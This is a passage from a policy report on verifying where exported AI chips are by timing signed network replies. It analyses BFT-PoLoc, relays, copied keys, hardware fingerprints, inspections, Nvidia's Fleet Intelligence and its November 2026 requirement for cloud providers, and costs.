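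IAPS warns that landmarks inside China would be exposed to physical attacks by the state, such as reading secrets from a server's memory. Designers of a system for locating chips anywhere would have to weigh that risk against the accuracy these landmarks would add. An exclusion test needs landmarks only in permitted territory, so the regulator can avoid the risk.

### How BFT-PoLoc handles dishonest landmarks

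Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* for networks where nobody trusts anyone, including the landmarks. "BFT" stands for Byzantine fortified trigonometry, and computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may lie or misbehave in any way at all. The system works as follows:

1. Each landmark times messages to other machines at known locations and fits a curve that gives the greatest distance seen for each delay.
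2. Every landmark within 2,000 km of the claimed location exchanges 20 signed messages with the machine and keeps the shortest time. The curve converts this into a greatest distance, D.
3. For each direction from the claimed location, the system calculates how far the machine could be while remaining within D of the landmark.
4. In each direction, it discards the smallest results, in proportion to the share of landmarks that it assumes are dishonest, and keeps the smallest of the rest.
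5. The uncertainty is the largest of these distances over all directions.

The third step is ordinary trigonometry. Let c be the distance from the landmark to the claimed location, and α the angle between the direction being tested and the direction pointing straight away from the landmark. The farthest the machine can be from the claimed location is

R = √(D² − c² sin²α) − c cos α

Suppose the landmark is 300 km from the claimed location and the machine's response time puts it within 500 km of the landmark. The machine could be up to 200 km from the claimed location in the direction away from the landmark, 400 km to either side, or 800 km in the direction of the landmark, on its far side. Landmarks in other directions reduce the larger distances.

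The fourth step guards against dishonest landmarks, which can support a false claim by reporting a very short time, giving a small R. If at most three of ten landmarks are dishonest, discarding the three smallest values in each direction leaves a result that at least one honest landmark supports. Sheng and colleagues prove that the machine then can't be farther from its claimed location than the stated uncertainty.

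The proof assumes that the curve never underestimates the distance to an honest landmark. A private line faster than any connection in the calibration would violate this assumption. Sheng and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They noticed that some servers well over 2,000 km away answered as quickly as closer ones, so they added such servers to the calibration, including some 3,500 km away. This protects against fast links that the landmarks have already measured, but not against one that an owner leases afterwards.

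Dishonest landmarks can also corrupt the calibration. If they claim to be farther apart than they are, the network looks faster, which enlarges every circle and causes more honest machines to fail the test. The system can discard the readings with the highest ratio of distance to delay, but some of these may come from honest landmarks with good connections. Discarding those may leave the curve too low, so the researchers suggest raising it by a correction factor, 1.2 in their example.

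With no dishonest landmarks, precision depended heavily on numbers:

| Landmarks | Uncertainty under 100 km | Uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% of machines | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The system tolerated far fewer dishonest landmarks than the mathematics might suggest. The researchers conclude that it can withstand 2% dishonest landmarks, or nine out of 450, with a 12% error rate. IAPS expects a worldwide system for chips to need several dozen landmarks at most, and 2% of 50 landmarks is just one.

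Sheng and colleagues suggest that the system could tolerate up to 10% compromised landmarks if it ignored a 60-degree sector around the direction of greatest uncertainty. That may be acceptable for a blockchain whose members are meant to be spread out. For export control it could be dangerous, because the ignored sector might contain China. A regulator is probably better off with a few landmarks that it owns and guards than with hundreds run by strangers.

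### What route tracing adds

Traceroute, a standard network tool, lists the routers a message passes through and the time taken to reach each one. IAPS hopes that traceroute, internet providers' logs and records from the exchanges where networks connect could help expose false locations.

Comparing measurements from several landmarks works well against a simple form of selective delay. If all traffic to a data centre enters through one router, the time from that router to the chip should be about the same whichever landmark sent the message. An owner who delays replies to some landmarks more than others makes that time vary. Gill and colleagues show that a locating system can detect the variation and use the shortest time, which leaves only the delay that the owner adds for every landmark.

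An owner with a larger network can exploit route tracing. Gill and colleagues considered an owner, such as a cloud provider, whose network connects to the internet in several distant cities. He can invent routers and delays inside his network, and with three or more widely spaced connections he could in theory make a machine appear anywhere. Some location methods also read city names from router names, which the owner chooses. The researchers found that methods using route information did worse against this kind of owner than methods using delay alone, because he had more evidence to falsify. The invented routes tend to be suspiciously roundabout, which investigators can look for.

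A private line is harder to detect because it may appear as a single step between two routers, however long it is, and doesn't have to pass through a public exchange that keeps records. Even so, records from other companies are more trustworthy than a trace through the owner's equipment, which the owner can edit. Those records could give a regulator reason to investigate a chip that passed a calibrated test, but the regulator shouldn't use the owner's trace to excuse a chip that failed.

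### What repeated measurement adds

Keeping the shortest of 20 times doesn't remove a delay that the owner adds to all 20, but it does force him to delay every answer. If even one message in a thousand gets an undelayed answer, that answer reveals the shorter distance. IAPS thinks that owners who want to avoid discovery would find it difficult to always keep their false locations consistent. This becomes harder if the regulator adds unannounced landmarks, since an owner who delays his answers to each landmark by a different amount has to know where all the landmarks are.

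Repeating a test does very little against a fast private line, because the line is fast every time. Repeating it through a compromised landmark is equally useless, but a second landmark under separate control could expose the false report.

IAPS, crediting the researcher Lennart Heim, suggests comparing each chip's round-trip times with its own records from earlier months, since a sudden rise or fall might mean that someone has moved the chip. A new internet provider could cause the same change, so this can only prompt an investigation. The method also requires an earlier period of honest operation for comparison, which is missing if a shell company ships its chips to China before anyone has switched them on.

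## Relays, copied keys and stand-in chips

An owner who can't make a distant chip answer sooner may try to have something else answer for it. Whether the distance bound still applies to the chip depends on what the reply contains and what else could have produced it.

### Why a plain relay fails

A relay is a device that passes messages between a landmark and a chip elsewhere. Suppose a company registers a chip in Kuala Lumpur and then moves it to Shenzhen. The company leaves an ordinary server at the registered internet address to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and return the signed answer. An IP address lookup would still show Malaysia.

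The server doesn't have the device key, so it must wait for the chip to sign each challenge from the landmark in Singapore. The challenge travels about 310 km to Kuala Lumpur and another 2,540 km to Shenzhen, and the signature returns the same way, for a round trip of 5,700 km. Light would need 19 ms to cover that distance, which is more than the 13.2 ms threshold for ruling out China from Singapore. The chip therefore fails even if the company has a light-speed link and the chip signs instantly. On ordinary connections, which are three to four times slower, the answer would take 57 to 76 ms.

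The relay has made things slightly worse for the company. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore in a straight line, so a direct answer could arrive after 17.3 ms. IAPS notes in its implementation outline that VPNs and proxies typically add delay.

A relay defeats a check that doesn't require a signature. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the network part of their certificates for rented GPUs has this weakness.

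### When the timed reply and the signature are separate

Because signing takes time, a designer might time an ordinary ping and ask for the signature afterwards. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the server would answer the ping in about 7 ms and then get the untimed signature from Shenzhen. The landmark would measure a short RTT and receive a valid signature, but they would come from two devices 2,540 km apart.

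The timed replies must depend on a secret that the server lacks, as they do in Brands and Chaum's distance-bounding protocol. Having the chip sign a record of the pings isn't enough, because the server can answer the pings itself and send the chip the record to sign. A design fails if an attacker who has everything except the secrets inside the chip could produce the timed reply, because the RTT would then locate the attacker's machine and give no information about the chip.

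The same problem can arise if the key is in a separate component. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers adding a second processor alongside existing AI chips to prove where they are. A timed signature from that processor would locate only the processor itself. If the owner could detach it and leave it in Malaysia, it would keep passing the location check while the AI chip worked in China. On an H100, the identity key is in the chip's own fuses, so the owner can't move the chip without moving the key. An add-on processor would need to be just as hard to separate from its AI chip.

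### When one chip answers for others

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 10,000 AI chips, keeps one server with eight of them and ships the other 9,992 to China. If the landmark challenges every registered chip, the eight can sign only with their own keys, so the other 9,992 challenges go unanswered.

The eight could stand in for the rest under a looser system, such as one where the landmark accepted an answer from any genuine chip of the right model, where every chip in a batch shared one key, or where the regulator trusted a single program on the site to report the whole inventory. IAPS expects that regulators would rather monitor groups of chips, such as those with the same buyer or shipper, than individual ones. Grouping the results would help investigators see which buyer or shipper keeps losing chips, but each result still has to come from a separate chip.

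Missing answers must also count against the owner, but this is difficult because chips break. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the failure rate in large clusters is "non-negligible", so a few hundred silent chips out of 10,000 might be faulty. IAPS's outline would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. But a smuggler could falsely report missing chips as broken, so the regulator would need to see some of the dead chips or have the owner return them.

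### When someone has copied the key

A copied key defeats the check completely. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur that holds a copy of the chip's key can sign each new number and answer the landmark in about 7 ms. The signature is valid, the certificate is genuine, and the chip in Shenzhen never has to contact the landmark. More measurements or a stricter threshold wouldn't expose this, because the computer that answers is in Kuala Lumpur.

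*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* therefore describes protecting the key as the main security issue for location checks built into chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists as an open research question how secure memory could stop owners from reading their chips' keys. By contrast, ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the key "unextractable". GeoComply sells location verification, and although designers of such hardware intend the key to be unextractable, no one can guarantee that it is.

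Research published in 2025 and 2026 showed that people with physical access to a server can extract attestation keys from widely used trusted hardware. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its technology's protections. That exclusion may be reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but in export control the suspect owns the building and can work on the hardware indefinitely.

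The extracted keys belonged to server processors, so this research doesn't show that anyone can read the identity key of an H100, but it does count against keeping the location key in the host. As an example of how a device could prove its identity, IAPS cites Jiang and colleagues' system for checking where cloud data is stored, which uses a protected area inside an Intel processor. A chip location check built the same way would depend on the kind of hardware that Intel says isn't protected against physical attacks.

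A key-extraction method does more damage if it takes less work per chip. Each chip has its own key, so an owner who wants to hide 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys. At four hours per chip, this would take one technician about 20 working years. If a software flaw let the owner read each key in a few seconds, the whole job would take a day. In either case, one inexpensive server could hold all the copied keys and respond to location checks for all the chips.

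Landmarks can detect a copied key if the original chip also answers. For example, if landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt each received a signature from the same key within 5 ms of sending a challenge, the circles of possible locations around them wouldn't overlap, so at least two devices must have the key. But the owner can prevent this detection by blocking the original chip from contacting landmarks.

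Some smugglers wouldn't bother to copy keys. A shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment can let its chips stop responding to location checks. Copied keys are more useful to a data centre operator who sends some chips to China and wants to stay in business, because that operator has to keep passing checks to buy more chips.

### Why no better protocol can replace the secret

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that, without a secret key, no exchange can prove a device's position against several attackers who work together, unless there are special limits on what the attackers can do. Under these conditions, a cleverer exchange or more landmarks would not help.

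An example on a straight line shows why. Two landmarks 1,000 km apart want proof that a device is at the midpoint:

1. Each landmark sends half of a challenge at light speed, and both halves reach the midpoint after 1.67 ms.
2. An honest device there combines the halves and answers immediately.
3. Each landmark receives the answer 3.33 ms after it sent its half.

Now suppose the midpoint is empty, but there are dishonest devices 100 km west and 100 km east of it. The western device receives the western landmark's half at 1.33 ms, keeps a copy and sends one to its partner. The eastern device does the same with the other half. Both devices have the whole challenge at 2 ms. Each calculates the answer and sends it 400 km to the nearer landmark, where it arrives at 3.33 ms, exactly when the honest answer would have.

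The timing matches because an honest answer from the midpoint would also pass the western device after 2 ms. By then, that device has received everything it needs to calculate the same answer. Adding landmarks doesn't help, because the attackers can place more devices. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) explains that the result holds even if the protocol uses mathematical problems too hard for the attackers to solve. Such problems protect a secret from people who don't know it, but here the dishonest devices know everything the honest one would.

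Researchers have looked for realistic limits on attackers that would make the task possible. Chandran and colleagues found a protocol that works if the attackers can't store all the information they receive. The landmarks would send so much random data that a dishonest device couldn't keep a full copy and pass it on. Buhrman and colleagues call this assumption "relatively hard to justify in practice". Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues point out in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that the 2009 schemes also needed restrictions on the attackers besides limited memory.

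Quantum physics at first seemed to offer a solution, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In the scheme that Buhrman and colleagues analyse, one landmark sends a single quantum particle and the other sends the instructions for measuring it. A dishonest device can't both keep the particle and forward it. If the attackers have no entangled particles (particles whose measurement results are linked even when far apart), they succeed in at most about 89% of rounds, so their chance of passing 40 rounds in a row is at most about 1%.

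But Buhrman and colleagues also prove that attackers who share enough entanglement in advance can break every scheme of this kind. Their general attack needs an enormous amount of entanglement. Later work reduced that amount, but it still grows exponentially, so a quantum scheme might still be secure against attackers with a realistic supply. Such a scheme would need equipment for sending and measuring quantum particles, which a software update could not add to an H100.

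The impossibility result applies when position is the device's only credential. Buhrman and colleagues mention a proposal by Adrian Kent that avoids it by having the device and the landmarks share a key that the attackers don't know. A chip's device key serves the same purpose, although the landmark doesn't need to know it. In the example, the two dishonest devices could still exchange the halves of the challenge, but neither could sign the answer.

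If the owner copies the key to both devices, the protection disappears. Each landmark's distance bound still holds for the device that answered that landmark, so the regulator learns that a device with the key is within that distance of the landmark. The regulator doesn't learn where the chip is, or whether anything is at the claimed address.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

A 2026 proposal would guard against copied keys by identifying GPUs from their hardware fingerprints. These come from small physical differences between chips, so the owner has no stored key to extract. In small-scale tests, a proof of concept recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

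That figure is the best result, and a method that makes no errors in a small test could still make many in a large system. If a method identified 50 out of 50 chips correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 6,000 mistakes in a register of 100,000 chips. Some fingerprints may also change as chips age or heat up, which only long tests on many chips of the same model would reveal.

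Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a GPU by the pattern of memory-reading times across its many small processing units. They measured this pattern for six hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU with 170 of these units, while the chip was fully loaded. The reading times typically varied by only 0.025%, and all 358 snapshots closely matched the first.

Alpay and Alpay then compared this chip with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 188 units. After they removed differences in average speed, a program assigned all 358 units to the correct chip. But these are different products, and a location check has to distinguish one H100 from thousands of others of the same design. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that this is possible.

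The fingerprint also stops a machine elsewhere from answering in the chip's place if that machine sends its own fingerprint, which would be different. But an owner who controls the machine can have it send a recording of the missing chip's fingerprint instead.

The recording would fit in a small file. In their test of a B200, Alpay and Alpay measured 148 processing units at 64 places in memory, which gives only 9,472 values. Asking for a different random selection each time wouldn't help, since the owner could look up any of them. The fingerprint is useful because it is stable, but that stability also keeps an old recording accurate. To resist this, a chip would need too many possible challenges for anyone to record all the answers, and each answer would have to be unpredictable from the others.

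Measuring a fingerprint also takes too long for it to serve as the timed reply. One full sweep of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, in which light could travel to a point 375,000 km away and back. A landmark would have to time a quick message and collect the fingerprint separately, so a machine in Kuala Lumpur could send the quick message while the chip in Shenzhen measured its own fingerprint, without anyone needing to record it beforehand. A much smaller measurement might be fast enough, but it would contain less information to distinguish one chip from another.

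A fingerprint could still be useful alongside a key, because a smuggler would have to copy both. An inspector could also use the fingerprint to check that a chip in a rack is the chip that left the factory, provided the inspector controls the measuring software. For either purpose, someone has to record each chip's fingerprint before export.

### Tamper resistance, per-chip checks and surprise inspections

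Per-chip checks are the easiest defence to run, since the messages are small enough for the landmark to challenge every chip. They stop a few chips from answering for many, and they allow the regulator to cancel one key without affecting other owners, but they can't detect a copied key. IAPS describes how mobile networks check each phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones and refuse to connect any that match. A list of copied chip keys would work the same way, but only after someone had discovered the copying.

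Tamper-resistant hardware is the only one of these defences that is meant to stop keys from being copied. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, whether or not they open the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* discusses an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. The same paper estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor with such protection in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

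Fitting the enclosure would require access to the chips. This could be practical for chips still in a warehouse or in a cooperative company's data centre, but it wouldn't help with any that smugglers already have. If the enclosure mistook rough handling for tampering, it would destroy an honest owner's expensive equipment, so the manufacturer would have to balance sensitivity against accidental losses.

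*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* notes that physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The drawback is that owners and governments have to let inspectors in, whereas a timed check requires no visit and can be done without revealing more than a chip's general location.

An inspection could also test for the deceptions that timing misses. The inspector would choose a server, disconnect it from the network and directly send each chip a new number to sign. No distant chip could answer, and a replica with only a copied label couldn't sign. A replica with a copied key could still sign, so the inspector should also give each chip a heavy calculation, which a small computer would take far longer to finish than a real AI chip.

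Inspectors wouldn't need to test every chip. If 10% of the chips at a large site were missing, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance. Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and arrive unannounced, because an owner with a few weeks' notice could borrow chips or bring some back.

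Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, so BIS could visit only a small share of data centres. Inspectors would have to visit some sites where every chip passes the timing test, as well as sites where chips fail or stop responding, because a data centre with copied keys would pass consistently.

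## Systems built and in use

Four systems from companies and researchers apply round-trip timing to AI chips: a prototype for Nvidia's H100, Google's reported tracking of its own chips, a design from the location company GeoComply, and Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres. No error rates are public for any of them.

| System | Physical bound or estimate? | Can the chip's owner switch it off? | Outside test of accuracy | Diverted chips caught |
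|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype | Not published | Not published | None published | None reported |
| Google's tracking | Not published | Google is the owner | None published | None reported |
| GeoComply's design | Described as both | Not published | None published | None reported |
| Fleet Intelligence | Estimate, according to press accounts | Yes | None published | None reported |

### The H100 prototype

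People usually cite the prototype as evidence that chips already on the market can take part in a location check. Transformer reports that the prototype's landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype successful but rudimentary. Neither account names the prototype's makers or gives the number of landmarks, the distances or the errors.

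The prototype supports the claim that an H100 can identify itself to a distant server without new hardware, but it does not support any claim about accuracy. The most important missing figure is how long the chip took to sign. If the prototype timed a full attestation, as Schambach and colleagues did, it could not have ruled out any location. Neither account mentions a test against an owner who was trying to cheat.

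The use of Cloud Run suggests that a regulator could get landmarks without buying servers. The regulator would have to trust Google about where the program ran, because customers choose only the region, and Google chooses the machine. If a landmark in Taipei were 30 km closer to Fujian than the regulator believed, the regulator would have to lower the light-speed threshold from 1.2 ms to 1.0 ms. The same error would hardly matter for a landmark in Singapore.

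### Google and GeoComply

Google reportedly tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. Its method isn't public, so it's unclear whether it uses round-trip timing. Even if the tracking is accurate, it is weak evidence that a similar system could detect smuggling. Google owns the chips, the hosts and the buildings, whereas an export check has to work when the host's owner is suspected of smuggling.

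GeoComply sells location checks to companies in heavily regulated industries and says its technology is on more than 200 million devices. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which GeoComply wrote with the nonprofit American Security Fund to support the bill of that name, explains how the company would check the location of AI chips. The bill would create demand for GeoComply's location checks, and the paper doesn't report any tests on AI chips.

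In GeoComply's design, a chip first proves its identity with a signature. Trusted "Ground Truth" servers in friendly countries then ping it. Each round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from that server, which gives a circle around the server, and the system looks for the area where the circles overlap. GeoComply doesn't explain whether each ping reply depends on the chip's key. If it doesn't, a relay could answer the pings in the chip's place.

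GeoComply claims that nobody can make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. This is true if the chip itself answers and the test uses the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. But the paper also says that internet signals travel at "predictable speeds", so a round-trip time can be converted into an approximate distance. The paper doesn't give the speed it would use for this conversion, so it's unclear whether a fast private line could make a chip appear closer than it is.

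The Ground Truth servers also ping one another, which would reveal a server in the wrong place. GeoComply presents this as protection against a compromised server. However, an attacker who controlled a server could have it answer the others normally but report a false round-trip time for a chip.

### What Nvidia disclosed in December 2025

Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a location check for its chips. Nvidia had shown the unreleased feature privately to customers and planned to offer it as optional software, according to TechInformed's summary of the report. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's approximate location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World. The feature was expected to come to Blackwell chips first, while Nvidia looked for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

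Two accounts of Nvidia's location software describe an estimate of where a chip is rather than a physical limit on how far away it can be. The Decoder reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, about as accurately as other internet-based services. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, a summary of an article in The Register, adds that the service would ping the chips and compare their response times with a table of expected values.

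A table of expected round-trip times gives a chip's most likely location, but an owner can delay the chip's replies to match the time for another place. Bangkok is about 1,430 km from Singapore, so a round trip over an ordinary connection, three to four times slower than light, would take roughly 29 to 38 ms. A chip in Hainan with a direct fibre to Singapore could answer sooner, and its owner could add a few milliseconds to make it appear to be in Bangkok. A server in Bangkok would reveal this, because the chip in Hainan couldn't answer it as quickly as a chip in Bangkok could. The accounts don't give the number or locations of Nvidia's servers.

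In its own post that month, Nvidia described an opt-in service that would help customers monitor power use, temperature and faults. The post didn't mention timing. Briefly's summary attributes the development to customer demand rather than proposed legislation.

Nvidia released the service free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

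### How Fleet Intelligence checks a chip

The launch post by Nvidia explains how the service works:

1. The customer installs an *agent*, a small program that runs in the background, on each server that contains GPUs.
2. The agent collects readings from the host, the GPUs and the network connections, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service.
3. Once a day, or on demand, the agent asks the GPU for measurements of its configuration. The GPU signs them, using certificates that lead back to Nvidia.
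4. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the values expected for approved firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The customer sees the result on a dashboard and can include it in a report.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware produced the evidence. This helps against smuggling even without timing. If a company sold most of its chips, those chips would stop passing the daily check unless the buyer kept them connected to the service, and an auditor could ask where they were. But the launch post doesn't mention a time limit for the chip's answer, so a pass doesn't limit how far away the chip could be.

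The check also covers only some of the chips that the service monitors:

| Generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.3.0 of the agent | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The Ampere entry comes from Nvidia's *Releases*, the notes that accompany each version of the agent.

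Fleet Intelligence surprisingly doesn't attest Hopper GPUs, although H100s can sign attestations and the prototype ran on them. Its only evidence about an H100 is the agent's report, and the owner could alter the agent to report an H100 that isn't there.

According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide to setting up the agent, Fleet Intelligence attests Blackwell and newer GPUs with confidential mode switched off. Owners can therefore prove which of these chips they have without that mode's slowdown. The guide doesn't give the time the signature takes.

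### Where the location on the dashboard comes from

The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", normally a data centre, state or country. Customers supply the zone when they connect a machine to the service, according to *Inventory*, a page of Nvidia's user guide. If they leave it out, the dashboard shows "Unassigned". In the older version that Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* covers, customers created the zones themselves and assigned machines to them on the dashboard. Tom's Hardware concluded from the grouping that the software can detect where the hardware is, but Nvidia's documentation doesn't support that.

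A compute zone is therefore a declared location, and a customer could put a server in Shenzhen into a zone called "Malaysia". The declaration could still be useful if Nvidia compared it with measured delays, but neither the launch post nor these guides describe such a comparison. Nvidia may be comparing them on its own servers without describing this to customers.

The value of a timing check in Fleet Intelligence would depend on whether Nvidia's servers measure the delay and whether the GPU takes part in the timed exchange, neither of which has been disclosed. If the agent measured the delay, the owner could alter the result. If the agent answered the timed messages without the GPU, the daily attestation could come from a GPU in a different country from the agent.

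### What the customer can switch off or inspect

The customer can remove the agent with one command or switch off individual components. Nvidia's example settings also include a proxy address. Data centres often use proxies for ordinary security reasons, but a proxy makes the sender's IP address poor evidence of location. Removing the agent stops the chip's reports without making the chip appear to be somewhere else. The missing reports matter only if Nvidia or a regulator responds to them.

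Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can write a sample of its output to a local file to see what it collects. The cloud service that receives the readings is not open in the same way. If Nvidia calculates locations from delays in that service, nobody outside the company can check the calculation by reading the agent's code.

Open code mainly reassures the customer, who can check that the agent reads data without changing the machine. A regulator, however, needs to know whether the customer is running the published agent or an altered one. The attestation Nvidia describes covers the GPU's configuration but not the agent, so an altered agent could forward a valid signature along with invented readings about the host.

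### China's questions about backdoors

In 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised security concerns about the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. PC Gamer reported that the authorities summoned Nvidia to confirm that the chip had no backdoors, or hidden means of access. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia repeated the denial in December 2025 when it announced the monitoring service, and added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology.

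Transformer links China's concerns to proposals in Congress to track exported chips, and points out that delay-based location checks require neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. A timed signature gives nobody access to the data the chip processes. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia could not use the monitoring software to switch off a smuggled chip even if it found one.

That answers the objection to a timed signature, but it doesn't prove Nvidia's denial. A Chinese customer can read the agent's code but has to trust Nvidia about what the chip's firmware does. The denial would also be harder to maintain if a later system followed IAPS's suggestion that chips might slow down or stop after failing to respond to location checks. Such a chip would have something close to a kill switch, even if Nvidia announced it.

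Transformer reports that Nvidia sees fears about backdoors and about tracking as one problem, a loss of trust among foreign customers. This may help explain why Nvidia presented the software in its announcement as a way to keep GPUs running, while press reports focused on smuggling.

### The requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, so that US export officials can audit the chips. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* presents the requirement as applying to such providers generally, while CBS News reports that it applies to "some" of them. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

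Under the new requirement, a provider that removes the agent breaks a condition set by its supplier. In June 2026, the agent was still a free service that providers could decline. The consequences of removing it are unclear because Nvidia has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

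How officials would receive the data isn't public either. They would have reason to get it directly from Nvidia, since a customer could edit a downloaded inventory report. They would also need old records to find out when a chip disappeared. Version 1.1 of the service kept data for 365 days by default but let customers change the period.

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Published accounts of the announcement don't break the number down by country or chip generation, so the share of these GPUs that can attest is unknown. For scale, Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that number. Most of the covered GPUs probably belong to companies that installed the software voluntarily, which smugglers had little reason to do.

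The new rule doesn't cover the shell companies that Grunewald describes, which aren't cloud providers and may never switch the servers on. It is better suited to a provider that installs its chips, passes its first checks and later sells some of the chips.

Huang defended the programme before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, presenting Fleet Intelligence as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. He said Nvidia has very little visibility once its direct customers have resold its chips inside complete systems, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. El Día's *Nvidia bajo presión* reported that he also reversed his 2025 position and acknowledged that smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China.

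El Día also reports that Huang described the technology for verifying chips' identity and location as still in development. Three days earlier, Nvidia had presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool that verifies both. The descriptions differ possibly because the monitoring and attestation are finished but the round-trip timing is not, which would fit the documentation. Neither account of his testimony mentions Fleet Intelligence finding a diverted chip.

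Senators pressed Huang hardest about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Huang testified that Nvidia had visited a data centre in Malaysia in connection with the company, and had suspended shipments after Nvidia wasn't allowed to open certain boxes at one site. US authorities are investigating whether some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang's earlier claim that he had counted every Megaspeed chip, citing reports that some had appeared in data centres in China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

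A timing check could not have verified what was in those boxes, because a chip without power can't respond. But Nvidia could have set a deadline for every chip it shipped to Megaspeed to be installed and responding to a nearby landmark. Megaspeed would then have had to unpack and connect the chips, or explain why they still weren't responding.

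## What it would cost, what the law would require and how it would help enforcement

Verifying the location of AI chips by round-trip time requires firmware, a network of landmarks, and people to investigate chips that fail the check. Published estimates include the firmware and landmarks, which are cheap, but not the investigations.

### The price of firmware and landmarks

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It expected the system to need several dozen landmarks at most. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmarks, at about $25,000 a year each, would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

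The number of landmarks explains only part of the difference. At $25,000 a year each, even 50 landmarks would use up the whole 2024 budget in under ten months. If "several years" means three, the 2024 estimate leaves less than $6,700 a year for each of 50 landmarks, even if the firmware cost nothing. The higher price seems more realistic, because the operator has to protect these servers from anyone trying to make them report false times.

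Both totals are small compared with the value of the chips. The landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year if spread over 100,000 chips, and these chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The higher total, $12.5 million, is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD set up the landmarks. This would save public money, but BIS would then depend on measurements by the companies whose sales it regulates.

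*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, also compared the costs. It concluded in September 2026 that ping-based timing was the cheapest option, according to the news site Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Showing that a chip is within 32 km of a landmark would require a reply within 0.21 ms, assuming the signal travels at light speed. That is roughly a quarter of the best time that Alpay and Alpay measured for a rented GPU. Few chips are likely to be that close to a landmark.

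### Timing compared with other checks

Avellar and Grunewald rated six ways to check where a chip is, considering only methods that someone could put into practice within about a year.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established |
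| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
| Round-trip timing | High | Not invasive | Novel |

Timing is the only method that Avellar and Grunewald rate as both highly effective and not invasive. Their effectiveness rating is a judgement about a method with no public error rates, so it should count for less than the same rating for inspections, which officials have used for years. Inspections take far more staff time, however, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases.

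Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, and AI could now generate a live feed that shows a data centre complying with the rules. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff on camera to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

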